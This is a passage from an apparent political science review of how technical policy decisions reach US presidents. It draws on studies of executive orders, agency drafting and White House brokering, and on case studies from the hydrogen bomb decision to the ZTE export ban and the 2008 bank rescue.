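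Farm policy fits the common view better, although not perfectly. Presidents rarely spoke about it in the later decades, but they responded when coverage rose, perhaps because of a drought, even though price supports are as technical as any subject in the study.

A president may speak about a bill that reporters were going to cover anyway, so the timing does not prove that the speech caused the coverage. The influence was also brief, lasting about three months at most on civil rights and fading even faster on clean air.

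The main tests of the typology use data that end in 2000 or earlier, but newer work has measured salience more carefully. Goehring, Lowande and Shiraito (2025), in *Learning About Presidential Power*, searched 51 newspapers for coverage of 1,174 unilateral presidential actions, such as executive orders and memoranda, issued between 1989 and 2021. They estimated each action's salience from which papers covered it, rather than just counting articles, because a story in a paper that covers few such actions is stronger evidence of salience than one in a paper that covers many. About half the actions received no coverage, and only 21 percent appeared in more than five articles. Presidents therefore regularly sign obscure measures, though many of these may be only formal approvals.

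Goehring and colleagues then compared Google searches for "President Obama" and "President Trump" around each action with searches in similar periods without one. They estimated that the most heavily covered actions raised searches by 46 percent over the following three days, although the paper's introduction gives the rise as 20 percent. The separate estimate for Obama is too imprecise to rule out no effect. News coverage accounted for nearly all of the increase, and actions that the press ignored had little effect. A president can therefore make an obscure subject salient by acting on it, and a researcher who measures salience afterwards will count the decision as a salient one. The newspaper count in Canes-Wrone and de Marchi's study has this weakness because it includes articles published after the vote.

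Presidents may also be able to change how complex an issue is, though Canes-Wrone and de Marchi assume they cannot. Cizmar argues in *"Easy Issues" in American Politics* that political discourse, not an issue's nature, makes it easy, although politicians can reframe issues only within limits. If a leader turns a dispute over emission standards into a question of whether foreigners should set American rules, the standards are as complex as before, but voters no longer need to understand them to have an opinion. The leader's own involvement has moved the issue from the operating room towards the hearing room.

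### From votes and speeches to decisions

These studies measure what Congress wrote into laws, how the House voted, what presidents said in public and what newspapers printed. None of them records who chose the content of an executive decision. For example, Clinton fought for NAFTA and won the House vote in 1993, which counts as a presidential success on a salient and complex issue. Clinton himself decided to back the agreement and to ask for side agreements on labour and the environment, but he did not choose most of the trade rules he was defending, because Bush's administration had negotiated the main text.

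A speech is closer to a decision than a vote is, but on the involvement scale it is evidence for step 2 at most.

The common view also conflates the claim that most decisions leaders make personally are salient with the claim that leaders personally make most salient decisions. The first can be true without the second. Suppose an executive makes 1,000 significant decisions a year, of which 50 are salient, and the leader personally makes 20, of which 15 are salient. Three-quarters of the leader's decisions are then salient, but others still make 70 percent of the salient decisions. The limits on a leader's time make the first claim plausible but the second less likely, because there can easily be more salient issues than the leader has time to decide.

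Case histories alone can't settle the question, because reporters and memoir writers reconstruct the president's part in famous decisions but seldom look for it in obscure ones. Well-documented cases will therefore tend to show leaders deciding salient matters. Starr suspected that presidents sometimes hide their part in risky choices, which would bias the record in the opposite direction, but probably in fewer cases.

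A sounder test would sample executive decisions rather than start from a list of well-known ones. It would measure salience before the leader became involved, score difficulty for the leader separately from difficulty for voters, and place each decision on the involvement scale. Executive orders are a promising place to begin because the archives often show who drafted them.

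## When do presidents move policy from the agencies into the White House?

Rudalevige traced who drafted several hundred presidential messages to Congress and several hundred executive orders. He was testing the political scientist Terry Moe's argument that presidents have strong reasons to centralize policymaking and will do so more and more.

In Moe's account, voters expect the president to run the whole government, but Congress writes the laws, and the departments answer to congressional committees as well as to the president. A president can't redesign Congress or the departments but can enlarge the White House staff. In a 1985 essay quoted in *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State* (Nou, 2025), Moe wrote that presidents think a stronger White House has "direct, undiluted payoffs", because their own people respond to them as nobody else does.

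The White House had about 43 full-time staff under Franklin Roosevelt and 560 in 1974, by Nou's figures, and the number later settled at around 400. The early growth fits Moe's argument better than the later decline does, but a head count doesn't measure how much policy the staff write.

Rudalevige accepts that presidents want control, but argues that to get it they need reliable information about what a policy would do and who would support it. Departments usually know more about the subject, while White House staff know more about the politics and are loyal only to the president. Using either source takes effort, but a department already employs people who draft bills, whereas a president who has the White House write one must find the experts, manage them and settle their disputes. Rudalevige therefore expects presidents to centralize only when that is the easiest way to get information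 they can trust.

### What raises and lowers central drafting

Between 1949 and 1996, presidents sent Congress 2,796 messages containing 6,926 specific legislative proposals. Rudalevige randomly sampled nearly 400 of these messages, spread across the administrations, and reconstructed the history of each from archives and published accounts. He placed each one on a scale from departmental work to White House work, with mixtures of the two in between. He used ordered probit, a statistical method for outcomes in ranked categories, to examine what affected a proposal's place on the scale.

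| Feature of the proposal or its setting | Effect on central drafting | Rudalevige's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| New to the president's programme | Raises it | Departments have no ready-made proposal |
| Cuts across several departments | Raises it | Somebody above the departments has to coordinate them |
| Reorganizes the executive branch | Raises it | Departments have a stake in the result |
| Large policy staff already in place | Raises it | Presidents use the staff they have |
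| Technically complex | Lowers it | Departments have the expertise |
| President's party controls Congress | Lowers it | Presidents have less reason to distrust outside expertise |

The first three features were the strongest predictors. Technical proposals tended to stay closer to the departments, which partly supports the common view. But Rudalevige expected technical subjects to produce joint drafting more often than purely departmental drafting, because a president who depends on a department's expertise also has more reason to fear that the department will use that expertise to get its own way.

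Rudalevige found little evidence that centralization increased over the 48 years once he took these features into account. Presidents as far back as Harry Truman had the White House write some proposals and left others to departments. Erwin Hargrove, who reviewed Rudalevige's book, thought it qualified Moe's theory "out of existence", but that slightly overstates the result because the statistical model controls for the president's capacity to make policy in-house. Moe expected centralization to happen mainly through a growing staff, so controlling for that capacity could hide part of the trend he predicted.

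The sample also ends before presidents began sending Congress far fewer complete bills, a change that Rudalevige (2020), in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*, dates to the George W. Bush administration. Bush sent a "blueprint" for his education reform, and Donald Trump's version of the 2017 tax law was a one-page outline. An outline may state the president's aims faithfully, but it leaves most of the content to legislators.

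### Who writes executive orders

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order without a vote in Congress, but in practice doesn't act entirely alone, because the order goes through a process called central clearance. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt required every draft to go first to the budget office, now called the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and then to the Attorney General. An order that John F. Kennedy issued in 1962 still governs the procedure.

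Rudalevige writes that executive orders "almost never spring complete from the pen of the president". OMB sends each draft to every agency that may have an interest, collects their comments and tries to settle their disagreements. Justice Department lawyers check that the order is legal. The head of OMB then sends the president the final text, with a memo that describes it and asks for a signature. Officials have defended this procedure to successive presidents as a way to protect them from embarrassment.

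*By Executive Order* (2021) measured how often executive orders originate outside the White House, using a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders that presidents issued from 1937 through 2004. Departments and agencies mainly wrote about six in ten, including 44 to 49 percent that they wrote almost entirely by themselves, according to Notice & Comment's *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*. Rosenblum's *Pluralizing the Executive* reports that the president's staff developed only about 20 percent on their own. Together, the figures imply that the staff led on roughly another fifth, with agencies contributing a good deal.

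Half of the orders took 33 days or less to prepare, but the slowest took 1,646 days, longer than a presidential term. Rudalevige also found 237 drafts that no president issued, most often because agencies objected (37 percent of cases). Some of those drafts mattered a great deal to the president at the time.

Rudalevige explains who writes an order by comparing the president to a carmaker. The carmaker buys tyres from specialists, who produce them cheaply and to a known standard, but it may design its own engine because the rest of the car depends on it. Likewise, the president gets an order from an agency when the subject is highly technical, when a statute calls for a routine order, or when the agency is loyal. The White House drafts it instead when the order affects several agencies, reorganizes the government or carries out a main priority, because an agency's draft would then take more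 work to check and renegotiate than to replace.

The evidence broadly fits this account. Agencies with a strong reputation for competence wrote more of their own orders, while the president's staff more often led on significant ones, especially those meant to pre-empt Congress. Some orders are both technical, which favors drafting by the agency, and a presidential priority, which favors drafting by the White House. Joint drafting seems more likely for these than drafting by either side alone, since agencies often contributed heavily even to the significant orders that the staff led.

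Rosenblum reports that the president's role grew slightly over the twentieth century. The balance between the White House and the agencies may have changed more since 2004. Trump issued 143 executive orders in the first hundred days of his second term, including some that earlier White Houses would have issued as memoranda or press releases.

### Where the White House puts its effort

The White House can also influence an agency by telling it which violations to pursue, which leaves much less of a paper trail than drafting does. Kiker and Lewis (2017), in *Policy Making and the President's Enforcement Power*, used a 2014 survey of 3,551 federal executives, who rated the influence of "the president/White House" over their agency's enforcement priorities from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal).

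Agencies averaged 1.48 overall. The average was 2.20 for agencies whose policies Barack Obama had mentioned in that year's State of the Union address or that had recently had a highly visible failure, and 1.33 for the rest. Most of the gap remained after Kiker and Lewis allowed for the agency's ideology and legal structure. The average also differed by structure, at 1.71 for cabinet departments and 0.97 for agencies outside both the departments and the president's own office. Congress had designed many of these outside agencies to be hard for a president to direct.

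The agencies reporting the most White House influence included the one that runs Medicare and was carrying out Obama's health law, the immigration enforcement agency, and the veterans' hospital system, then in the middle of a scandal. The technical complexity of health insurance and hospital management evidently didn't keep the White House out. The measure combines two kinds of salience, because a mention in the address reflects the president's agenda, while a scandal may force an issue onto that agenda. On average, the executives reported more influence from Congress (1.78) than from the White House, and Congress was also more involved in the priority agencies.

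The White House is much less interested in whether agencies can do their work. Bednar and Lewis (2023), in *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State*, argue that voters reward presidents for policies and rarely notice management until something goes wrong. A president who replaces an agency's old computers pays for them now, but a successor may get the benefit. They therefore expect presidents to normally neglect most agencies.

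The first test of this used appointments. George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Joe Biden took office with a combined 4,491 vacant positions that required Senate confirmation. At any given moment, a vacant post concerned mainly with policy was 59 percent more likely to receive a nominee than an ordinary post, and one concerned mainly with management was about a third less likely. Agencies furthest from the president's ideology also waited longer. Obama took an average of 134 days to name people to posts at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Trump took 384.

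These data provide weaker evidence that presidents favour agencies carrying out their priorities. The estimate was in the expected direction in all four versions of the statistical model but was distinguishable from zero in only one.

Bednar and Lewis also used a 2020 survey that asked federal executives how much effort the White House made to ensure that their agency had what it needed. More than half answered "none" or "little", and about 21 percent answered "a good bit" or "a great deal". When asked about congressional committees, just over half answered "a good bit" or "a great deal". Executives in agencies that were presidential priorities reported more White House support than those in other agencies only when the agencies were conservative. Among the most liberal agencies, executives in priority agencies reported slightly less support, presumably because Trump wanted some of those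 agencies to do less. Only 9 percent of the executives contacted completed the survey, and it covers a single administration in the year of the pandemic, so the pattern of neglect is more convincing than the exact percentages.

The White House also shapes regulations while agencies are still working on them. Nou, a law professor who once advised the White House office that reviews regulations, calls this presidential brokering. The brokers are usually staff of the Domestic Policy Council or the National Economic Council. Both councils nominally consist of Cabinet members, but White House aides run them from day to day.

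A broker collects options from the agency writing the rule and from other parts of the executive branch, then has the different sides argue over them. Officials settle what they can and send the remaining disagreements upwards. Informal working groups are far more common than the formal process, in which a standard memo goes from a committee of agency officials to a committee of deputy heads and then to a committee of Cabinet members. The memo goes to the president only if the Cabinet members still disagree.

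Bill Clinton gave the Domestic Policy Council the lead in carrying out the 1996 welfare law, including a rule that tightened the disability standard for children. In Trump's first term, the two councils helped advance a rule that let employers give workers tax-free money to buy their own health insurance. Biden set out the procedure in a public directive in 2021.

Brokering gives the White House expertise it lacks and makes agencies more willing to accept the result. It also takes a lot of officials' time and happens almost entirely out of public view, and the aides in charge may have aims that differ from the president's. Nou sees strong signs that Trump's second administration has not followed the practice, although in February 2025 he ordered the heads of independent regulatory agencies to consult both councils regularly. By one count, agencies lost 192 of 246 court challenges during his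 first term. Nou suggests that skipping brokering may partly explain the losses, but some of the policies might have lost however carefully officials had prepared them.

### What central control costs

Rudalevige found that bills written in the White House were less likely to pass, even after he allowed for their complexity, the president's popularity and the party balance in Congress. His explanation is that these bills tend to fall under the jurisdiction of several congressional committees, and that drafting them centrally bypasses the departmental officials who know the committees' staff.

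Agencies may suffer more lasting damage. In *Quitting in Protest*, Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020) model how central direction affects civil servants who care about policy. Their model resembles Aghion and Tirole's, but it also lets civil servants resign.

Policies lie on a line, with the current policy at 0. Someone whose ideal policy is *p* values a policy *x* at

|*p*| − |*p* − *x*|,

which is how much closer *x* is to their ideal than the current policy is. The president's ideal is *r* and the official's is *b*. Each of them has to work to turn an aim into a usable proposal. Effort *e* is also the probability of success, and it costs *e*². A president who succeeds imposes *r*. If only the official succeeds, the president accepts the official's proposal as long as it is no worse than the current policy.

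Suppose the president and the official both want a policy at 0.5. If the president has no staff to develop proposals, the official chooses an effort of 0.25, which is also the chance of a usable proposal. Once the president can develop proposals too, each chooses an effort of 0.20. The official works less, as the agency does in Aghion and Tirole's model, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises to 0.36. The president's payoff, net of effort, rises from 0.125 to 0.14.

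If the official instead wants to move policy in the opposite direction, the president would reject anything the official proposed, so the official does nothing. Working alone, the president chooses an effort of 0.25 and gets a payoff of 0.0625 instead of zero. In this example, the ability to develop policy centrally is worth about four times as much to a president facing a hostile agency as to one facing a like-minded agency.

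Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that presidents always gain from being able to compete with an agency, which would confirm Moe's view of presidents' incentives. But their equations contain an exception. If the president and the official both want a policy at 0.8, the president's payoff falls slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31, because the better odds no longer make up for the president's own effort. A president who agrees with an agency on a large change may therefore do better without the ability to compete with it.

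Officials quit because they dislike carrying out policies they oppose. Resigning spares them from taking part, but it doesn't stop the policy, and it ends their chance to shape policy under a later president. Suppose a hostile president imposes a policy at −0.1, and there is an even chance that the next president will want 0.5. Every official whose ideal is above zero loses 0.1 by staying, however strong their views. An official who wants 0.5 quits, because they can expect to gain 0.07 from waiting. An official who wants 1 stays, because a shift in the right direction is worth more to them and they can expect to gain about 0.13. A policy at −0.2 would lead both to quit.

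In the model, people who care only about their pay replace those who leave. As the parties alternate in office, agencies lose their committed moderates and keep officials who hold extreme views or make little effort. Most of the harm falls on the next president from the other party, so the incumbent has little reason to hold back. Cameron and de Figueiredo therefore expect centralization to increase over time. Rudalevige did not find such an increase in either of his studies.

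The model is theoretical, although some evidence fits it. By late 2017 more than half of the career diplomats in the two highest ranks had reportedly left the State Department. Studies that Cameron and de Figueiredo cite found that departures rise after a change of party, particularly among the most senior officials and those who disagree most with the new president. The finding about those who disagree most seems to conflict with the model's prediction that moderates leave first while the most extreme opponents wait. The discouraging effect on agency staff depends on assuming that the president's work replaces the agency's. A president who publicizes an agency's programme may instead encourage its staff.

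Agencies still have to carry out what the White House writes. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) examines whether agencies later completed regulations in response to 103 executive orders issued between 1988 and 2004. Writing an order centrally in the White House made little difference by itself, but agencies whose structure protects them from presidential control were less likely to respond to orders written without their input. Agencies were also more likely to respond when the order was specific and when they had the capacity to comply.

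A lack of agency capacity therefore limits presidents even when nobody resists them. Obama's health law depended on new online insurance marketplaces, but according to Bednar and Lewis, his administration put more effort into creating the policy than into ensuring that the health department could deliver it. The launch in 2013 was a disaster. A White House that neglects an agency for years can take over writing its policy much faster than it can replace the staff needed to carry it out.

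### Where the evidence about the president runs out

Late in Jimmy Carter's term, an aide sent OMB a draft executive order that "Stu would like to have signed as soon as possible", referring to Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's chief domestic policy adviser. An OMB lawyer answered that it didn't look, smell or read like an executive order, and the aide replied that Stu still wanted one. Rudalevige's account of the exchange doesn't mention what Carter himself wanted.

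Most research on centralization can't separate the president from the staff either. The study of executive orders separates the agencies from the Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB and its many career civil servants. Kiker and Lewis's survey treated the president and the White House as one, so an executive who took instructions from an aide would have given the same answer as one who heard from Obama himself. Cameron and de Figueiredo's "president" also includes the staff who do the research and drafting.

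The law professor Tara Leigh Grove interviewed White House officials from four administrations (both Bushes, Obama and Trump's first term) about the president's personal involvement. She concluded that "direct presidential involvement is the exception rather than the rule", as quoted in Notice & Comment. On most directives, agency officials argue among themselves under OMB's supervision, and the president gets involved when a final draft is ready to sign, which is step 1 on the involvement scale. Former officials may misremember, and they may know little about what a president said privately to a senior aide, but Grove's finding fits the clearance procedure and the limits on a president's time.

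If she is right, even an order written entirely by the president's staff will usually be a formal approval. Authorship can also understate the president's role, since an agency may write every word of an order at the president's request (step 2), as with Eisenhower and Social Security coverage.

Brokering provides better evidence when it follows the formal route, because it can leave the marked options memo required in step 3. The files would also show which disputes officials settled at lower levels, and so which parts of a policy the president never considered.

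Drafting records are least useful when a leader acts without a process. In February 2025 Trump proposed that the United States take over Gaza. According to *New York Times* reporting that Nou cites, the State Department and the Pentagon had held no meetings on the idea, no working group had studied it, and the Pentagon had not estimated the troops or money required. Such a proposal may be far more personal than most executive orders, but a researcher who samples drafts would miss it.

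## How does a technical matter come to be decided by the leader?

Foreign policy scholars have argued since the 1960s over whether presidents can control their own departments, let alone act without them as Trump did over Gaza. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) gives three possible explanations of why the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962, after spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles there. The first is that John F. Kennedy's government worked out the best response as if it were one person. The second is that the armed forces and intelligence agencies produced the outcome by following their routines. The third is that officials with different jobs and views of the problem bargained their way to it. In this third explanation, which became the best known, the president is the strongest player but shares power with the others, and the result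 may be something nobody wanted.

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replied that presidents shape the bargaining. They appoint the main bargainers, choose whom to listen to and can demand new options. Agencies set policy by themselves only when the president isn't paying attention, and presidents pay attention to what they consider important. Krasner also thought the bargaining theory was politically dangerous, because it gives leaders an excuse for their failures and leaves voters with nobody to punish.

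If Krasner is right, leaders decide the issues that are salient to them. Public salience matters only if it changes what the leader cares about, and complexity does not stop a president who wants to decide. The argument is hard to test, though, because the easiest way to learn what presidents value is to see what they spend time on. A fair test needs evidence of their priorities from before the decision.

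Kennedy's conduct in the missile crisis mostly supports Krasner. At the start he ruled out both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy alone, and he later overruled his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site in Cuba. Hoyt (2000) points out in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* that Kennedy missed much of the bargaining that supposedly produced the blockade. He was campaigning in Connecticut on October 17, and the next evening he told his advisers what he had chosen. Hoyt concludes that the bargaining theory applies only when a divided group has to decide and no member can settle the matter alone.

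A mistaken technical estimate narrowed Kennedy's choice. He at first favoured an air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force's existing plan was for about 500 sorties to accompany an invasion, although there were only some 40 known missile sites. Because its manuals classified the missiles as mobile, its commander would not promise that a small strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts established the following week that moving the missiles would take days, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade. Krasner doubts that a better estimate would have changed the decision, because Kennedy had other reasons to avoid a surprise attack, but he concedes that presidents short of time may have to accept the options that agencies give them. Kennedy's choice was at step 3 on the involvement scale, and it still depended on other people's assessment of the options.

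A newer study, *Informing the Leader*, examined 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War. Advisers' posts affected what information they gave the president and how uncertain they made it sound, but not which policies they recommended.

### Types of decision

Rosati (1981), in *Developing a Systematic Decision-Making Framework*, built on Krasner's point by classifying decisions according to who is involved. A president who is closely involved dominates the decision. When several agencies are involved but the president isn't, they may bargain as Allison described. When neither the president nor rival agencies take an interest, one office decides. For example, in 1971 a State Department bureau largely handled the American response to an insurgency in Sri Lanka without opposition from any other agency, even though Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger were running most foreign policy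 from the White House.

Rosati's main case was SALT I, the first negotiations with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear missiles. Under Lyndon Johnson, a group of officials led by Morton Halperin assembled the American proposal. The journalist John Newhouse believed that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted it only because it neither limited missile defences nor banned missiles with several warheads. Under Nixon, the White House took control of the subject. Missiles were about as complicated under both presidents, so complexity is unlikely to explain the change.

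Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that presidents have the most influence over setting the agenda and choosing among options, while agencies have the most over developing the options and carrying out the choice. George H. W. Bush set the goal of reversing Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, when he could have settled for protecting Saudi Arabia, and he made important public commitments with little consultation. The armed services then had a large say in which targets to bomb and which weapons to use.

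### Presidents have more room to decide in foreign affairs

In 1966 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the United States has "two presidencies", one for domestic policy and a more powerful one for foreign affairs. Congress had enacted 65 percent of presidents' foreign policy proposals between 1948 and 1964, compared with 40 percent of their domestic ones. Later studies of congressional votes mostly failed to find this gap. *Toward a Broader Understanding of Presidential Power* (Canes-Wrone, Howell and Lewis, 2008) argues that votes had become a poor test, because Congress increasingly leaves foreign policy to the president and votes on less of it.

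They looked first at budgets, which Congress can't easily hand over. For each agency and year from 1969 to 2000, they measured the president's success as

−|% change the president requested − % change Congress enacted|.

If the president asks for 10 percent more and Congress grants 4 percent more, the score is −0.06. Across 607 observations, foreign and defence agencies scored about 0.08 higher than domestic agencies. For an agency with a $1 billion budget, Congress therefore came about $80 million closer to the president's request if the agency dealt with foreign affairs or defence.

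Their second test used the design of 407 agencies that Congress or the executive created between 1946 and 2000. A president can direct an agency more easily if it has a single head instead of a commission, has no rule requiring a balance of parties, has no fixed terms for its leaders, and is part of a Cabinet department or the president's own office. Foreign and defence agencies were 27 percentage points more likely than other agencies to have all four features, after allowing for other differences.

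Canes-Wrone and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the president's ability to act before Congress does and partly to the president's better information. They add that voters judge presidents on foreign policy even though most foreign issues have low public salience. A president may therefore have a strong reason to care about an issue that hardly appears in the polls.

Both tests suggest that a president who wants to decide a technical matter personally will face fewer legal obstacles if it concerns weapons or foreign trade than if it concerns, say, farm subsidies. But they measure presidents' influence against Congress, so they don't show whether the president or the Pentagon made the decision.

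Four technical matters that presidents decided illustrate how such a subject can reach them. These cases are famous largely because a president decided them, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb, 1950

The experts on the hydrogen bomb worked for or advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. On September 23, 1949, Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years before most American officials expected it to. He apparently first heard of the hydrogen bomb in early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to answer the Soviet test with a weapon 800 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed Truman for a crash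 programme.

The AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed this. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) followed a two-day meeting in late October, at which they also heard from the State Department and the military. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, added a statement describing the bomb as a weapon that in practical effect was "almost one of genocide" (Nuclear Museum). The AEC's five commissioners disagreed among themselves, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent their views straight to Truman in a memorandum (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). He had not given copies to the secretaries of state and defense, but enclosed two spares in case Truman wanted to pass them on.

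Truman asked those two secretaries and Lilienthal to advise him as a special committee. By then the main options were to go ahead, renounce the weapon, or wait while the government reviewed its strategy or approached the Soviet Union. On January 31, 1950, the committee recommended that the AEC find out whether the bomb was feasible. Lilienthal signed the recommendation but explained his doubts to Truman in a meeting of about seven minutes, in which Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb.

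Truman's decision to go ahead with the bomb fits step 3 because he had known the case against it since November and, earlier in January, had told an aide that a Joint Chiefs memorandum in favour of it made a lot of sense. The meeting itself looks like formal approval, since it lasted seven minutes and considered a single recommendation. According to History Today, Truman had little doubt about the outcome, although he complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment".

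Truman left much of the rest to others. In his letter to Lilienthal, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he told the AEC and the Defense Department to settle the scale and pace of the work between them. He also ordered a review of American strategy, which produced the policy paper *NSC 68*. The advice behind the review raised the question of whether testing the bomb's feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that would follow a successful test.

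In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman says only that he has told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. That March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon of a different design nine months later.

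### Reagan and missile defence, 1983

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon and its laboratories had most of the expertise but had not recommended anything so ambitious.

Reagan had disliked relying on the threat of retaliation since before he became president. In 1979 he visited the air defence headquarters in Colorado and learned that the United States could track an incoming missile but not stop it. Supporters of missile defence from outside the government, including Teller, met him at the White House in 1982. On February 11, 1983, the Joint Chiefs told him that defence deserved more emphasis. They expected further study, but less than six weeks later Reagan announced missile defence as a national goal.

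A few White House aides wrote the passage in secret. The secretaries of state and defense learned of it only days before the speech, and some Pentagon officials tried to delay it. Reagan had no worked-out alternatives and no serious cost estimate. This was step 4. He had thought about the subject for years but spent very little time on the options, and the main technical studies began after the speech.

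The programme continued despite the studies' mixed findings. It cost roughly $30 billion over the following decade without producing the shield Reagan had described. At Reykjavik in 1986, talks on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons collapsed when Reagan refused to confine the programme's research to laboratories.

Missile defence had gone very differently under Johnson, whose administration resisted strong pressure to build a system until September 1967 (*The ABM Puzzle*, 2006). His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then gave a speech arguing that a large system would only lead the Soviets to build more missiles, and announcing a small system. This was a compromise between McNamara and the Joint Chiefs, of the kind Allison's bargaining theory predicts. The technology had changed by 1983, but the larger difference was that Reagan himself wanted a missile shield.

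### George W. Bush and stem cells, 2001

Scientists can obtain embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue, by destroying human embryos a few days old. Congress had banned federal funding for the destruction of embryos, but Bill Clinton's health department concluded that it could still fund research on the cells if someone else had paid for extracting them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had the scientific expertise, was preparing to award grants when George W. Bush took office. Bush had campaigned against funding this research, but his own administration would soon be paying for it unless he intervened.

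Bush returned to the subject repeatedly for several months. He talked to scientists, ethicists and patients' groups, and heard Pope John Paul II's objections in July. He could fund research under Clinton's rules, fund none of it, or accept his staff's compromise of funding work only on cells that scientists had already extracted. He announced the compromise in a televised speech on August 9, 2001. Because he chose among worked-out options, the decision belongs on step 3.

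The compromise depended on a technical estimate. The NIH had told the White House that more than 60 usable groups of cells, known as lines, already existed. Only about 20 ever became available to researchers. With an accurate count, the compromise would have looked much closer to a ban. Bush was better prepared than Kennedy was in 1962 and had far more time, but he too relied on a figure he couldn't check.

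Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to allow funding for more embryonic stem cell lines, and Bush vetoed both bills. Barack Obama lifted the restriction within two months of taking office. The science had not changed enough to explain the reversal, which is strong evidence that the policy depended on who was president.

### Trump and ZTE, 2018

Export control officials in the Commerce Department had spent years investigating ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had illegally shipped American technology to Iran and North Korea. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 and promised to discipline the employees responsible. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had instead paid many of them bonuses and lied about it. The department then banned American firms from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE could not make most of its products without American parts, so it halted its main operations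 within weeks.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, raised the ban with Trump in a telephone call on May 8. Five days later Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. He said that too many Chinese jobs had been lost and that he had instructed the Commerce Department "to get it done". John Bolton, then the national security adviser, later wrote that Trump had treated the reversal as a favour to Xi. Bolton had fallen out with Trump by the time he wrote this, but Trump publicly linked the decision to the trade talks and his relationship with Xi.

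Step 4 occurred when Trump overrode an agency that had acted less than a month earlier. Nothing public indicates that anyone gave him a set of options beforehand. He left the terms to the Commerce Department, which in June required ZTE to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its board and accept American compliance monitors. The department lifted the ban in July. The Senate had voted to restore it, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped the provision.

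The ban had meant little to most American voters before Trump wrote about it, so public salience can't be why it reached him. The case is also a precedent for later decisions on AI chip exports.

### The bank rescue, 2008

Salience alone is not enough to make a president take over a decision. The financial crisis of September 2008 was as salient as economic policy gets, and extremely technical. To run the rescue, George W. Bush relied on his Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and on Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and a scholar of the Great Depression.

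Three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, Paulson and Bernanke told Bush that they needed Congress to approve a huge rescue fund. He agreed the same day. Bush argued for the plan on television and lobbied Congress, which first rejected it and then approved $700 billion on October 3. The law gave the Treasury secretary, not the president, the power to spend the money.

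Paulson had told Congress that he would buy the banks' bad mortgage investments. Within two weeks he was using the money to buy shares in the banks instead, starting with $125 billion for nine large banks. The change began with Paulson, Bernanke and their staffs, and Bush approved it. Bush could have stopped the rescue by refusing, so he personally decided that there would be one (step 2), but he merely approved most of its contents (step 1).

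Several things made it easy for Bush to delegate. His advisers agreed on the need for a rescue, he trusted them, and markets were falling too fast for him to learn the subject. Bernanke's Federal Reserve also had a legal right to act independently. Bush's approval rating was around 30 percent or lower, so tying himself more visibly to the plan would have won few votes in Congress.

In December, Bush made the decision himself. Congress had failed to pass a rescue for the car makers General Motors and Chrysler, so he had to choose between lending them money from the bank fund and risking their collapse just before he left office. He lent them $17.4 billion, which fits step 3. Bush thus delegated the more technical question and decided the less technical one in the same crisis.

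### Six routes upward

The cases suggest six ways for a technical matter to reach the leader. The table shows which of them were at work in each.

| Route | Hydrogen bomb | Missile defence | Stem cells | ZTE | Bank rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock between agencies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shock | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Bargaining with a foreign leader | No | No | No | Yes | No |
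| Moral question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Outsiders with access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Leader's own interest | Little sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little sign |

A shock gets the leader's attention, but the leader may still delegate. Truman and Bush both faced a shock, but Truman had to choose because his advisers disagreed, while Bush's advisers agreed on what he should do. Deadlock among advisers therefore explains the difference between the two cases better than the shock does. Disagreement doesn't always leave the decision to the leader, because officials can settle it among themselves, as they did over Johnson's SALT proposal. Deadlock also doesn't explain why Reagan and Trump got involved, since neither waited for his departments to disagree.

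Moral questions weaken the case for leaving a matter to experts. The NIH could count stem cell lines, but its expertise gave it no special authority on whether an embryo has a right to life. Morality had a less direct effect on Truman's 1950 decision about the hydrogen bomb. Moral disagreement helped divide his advisers, which forced him to choose, but before deciding he asked about Soviet capabilities.

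The clearest reason for a leader to take over a technical decision is to bargain with a foreign leader, although only the ZTE case shows this. Xi could offer trade concessions, which the export control officials had no power to accept. A president can trade one department's decision for a gain in another department's field, and the officials who understand the decision best may not know that it is open to negotiation.

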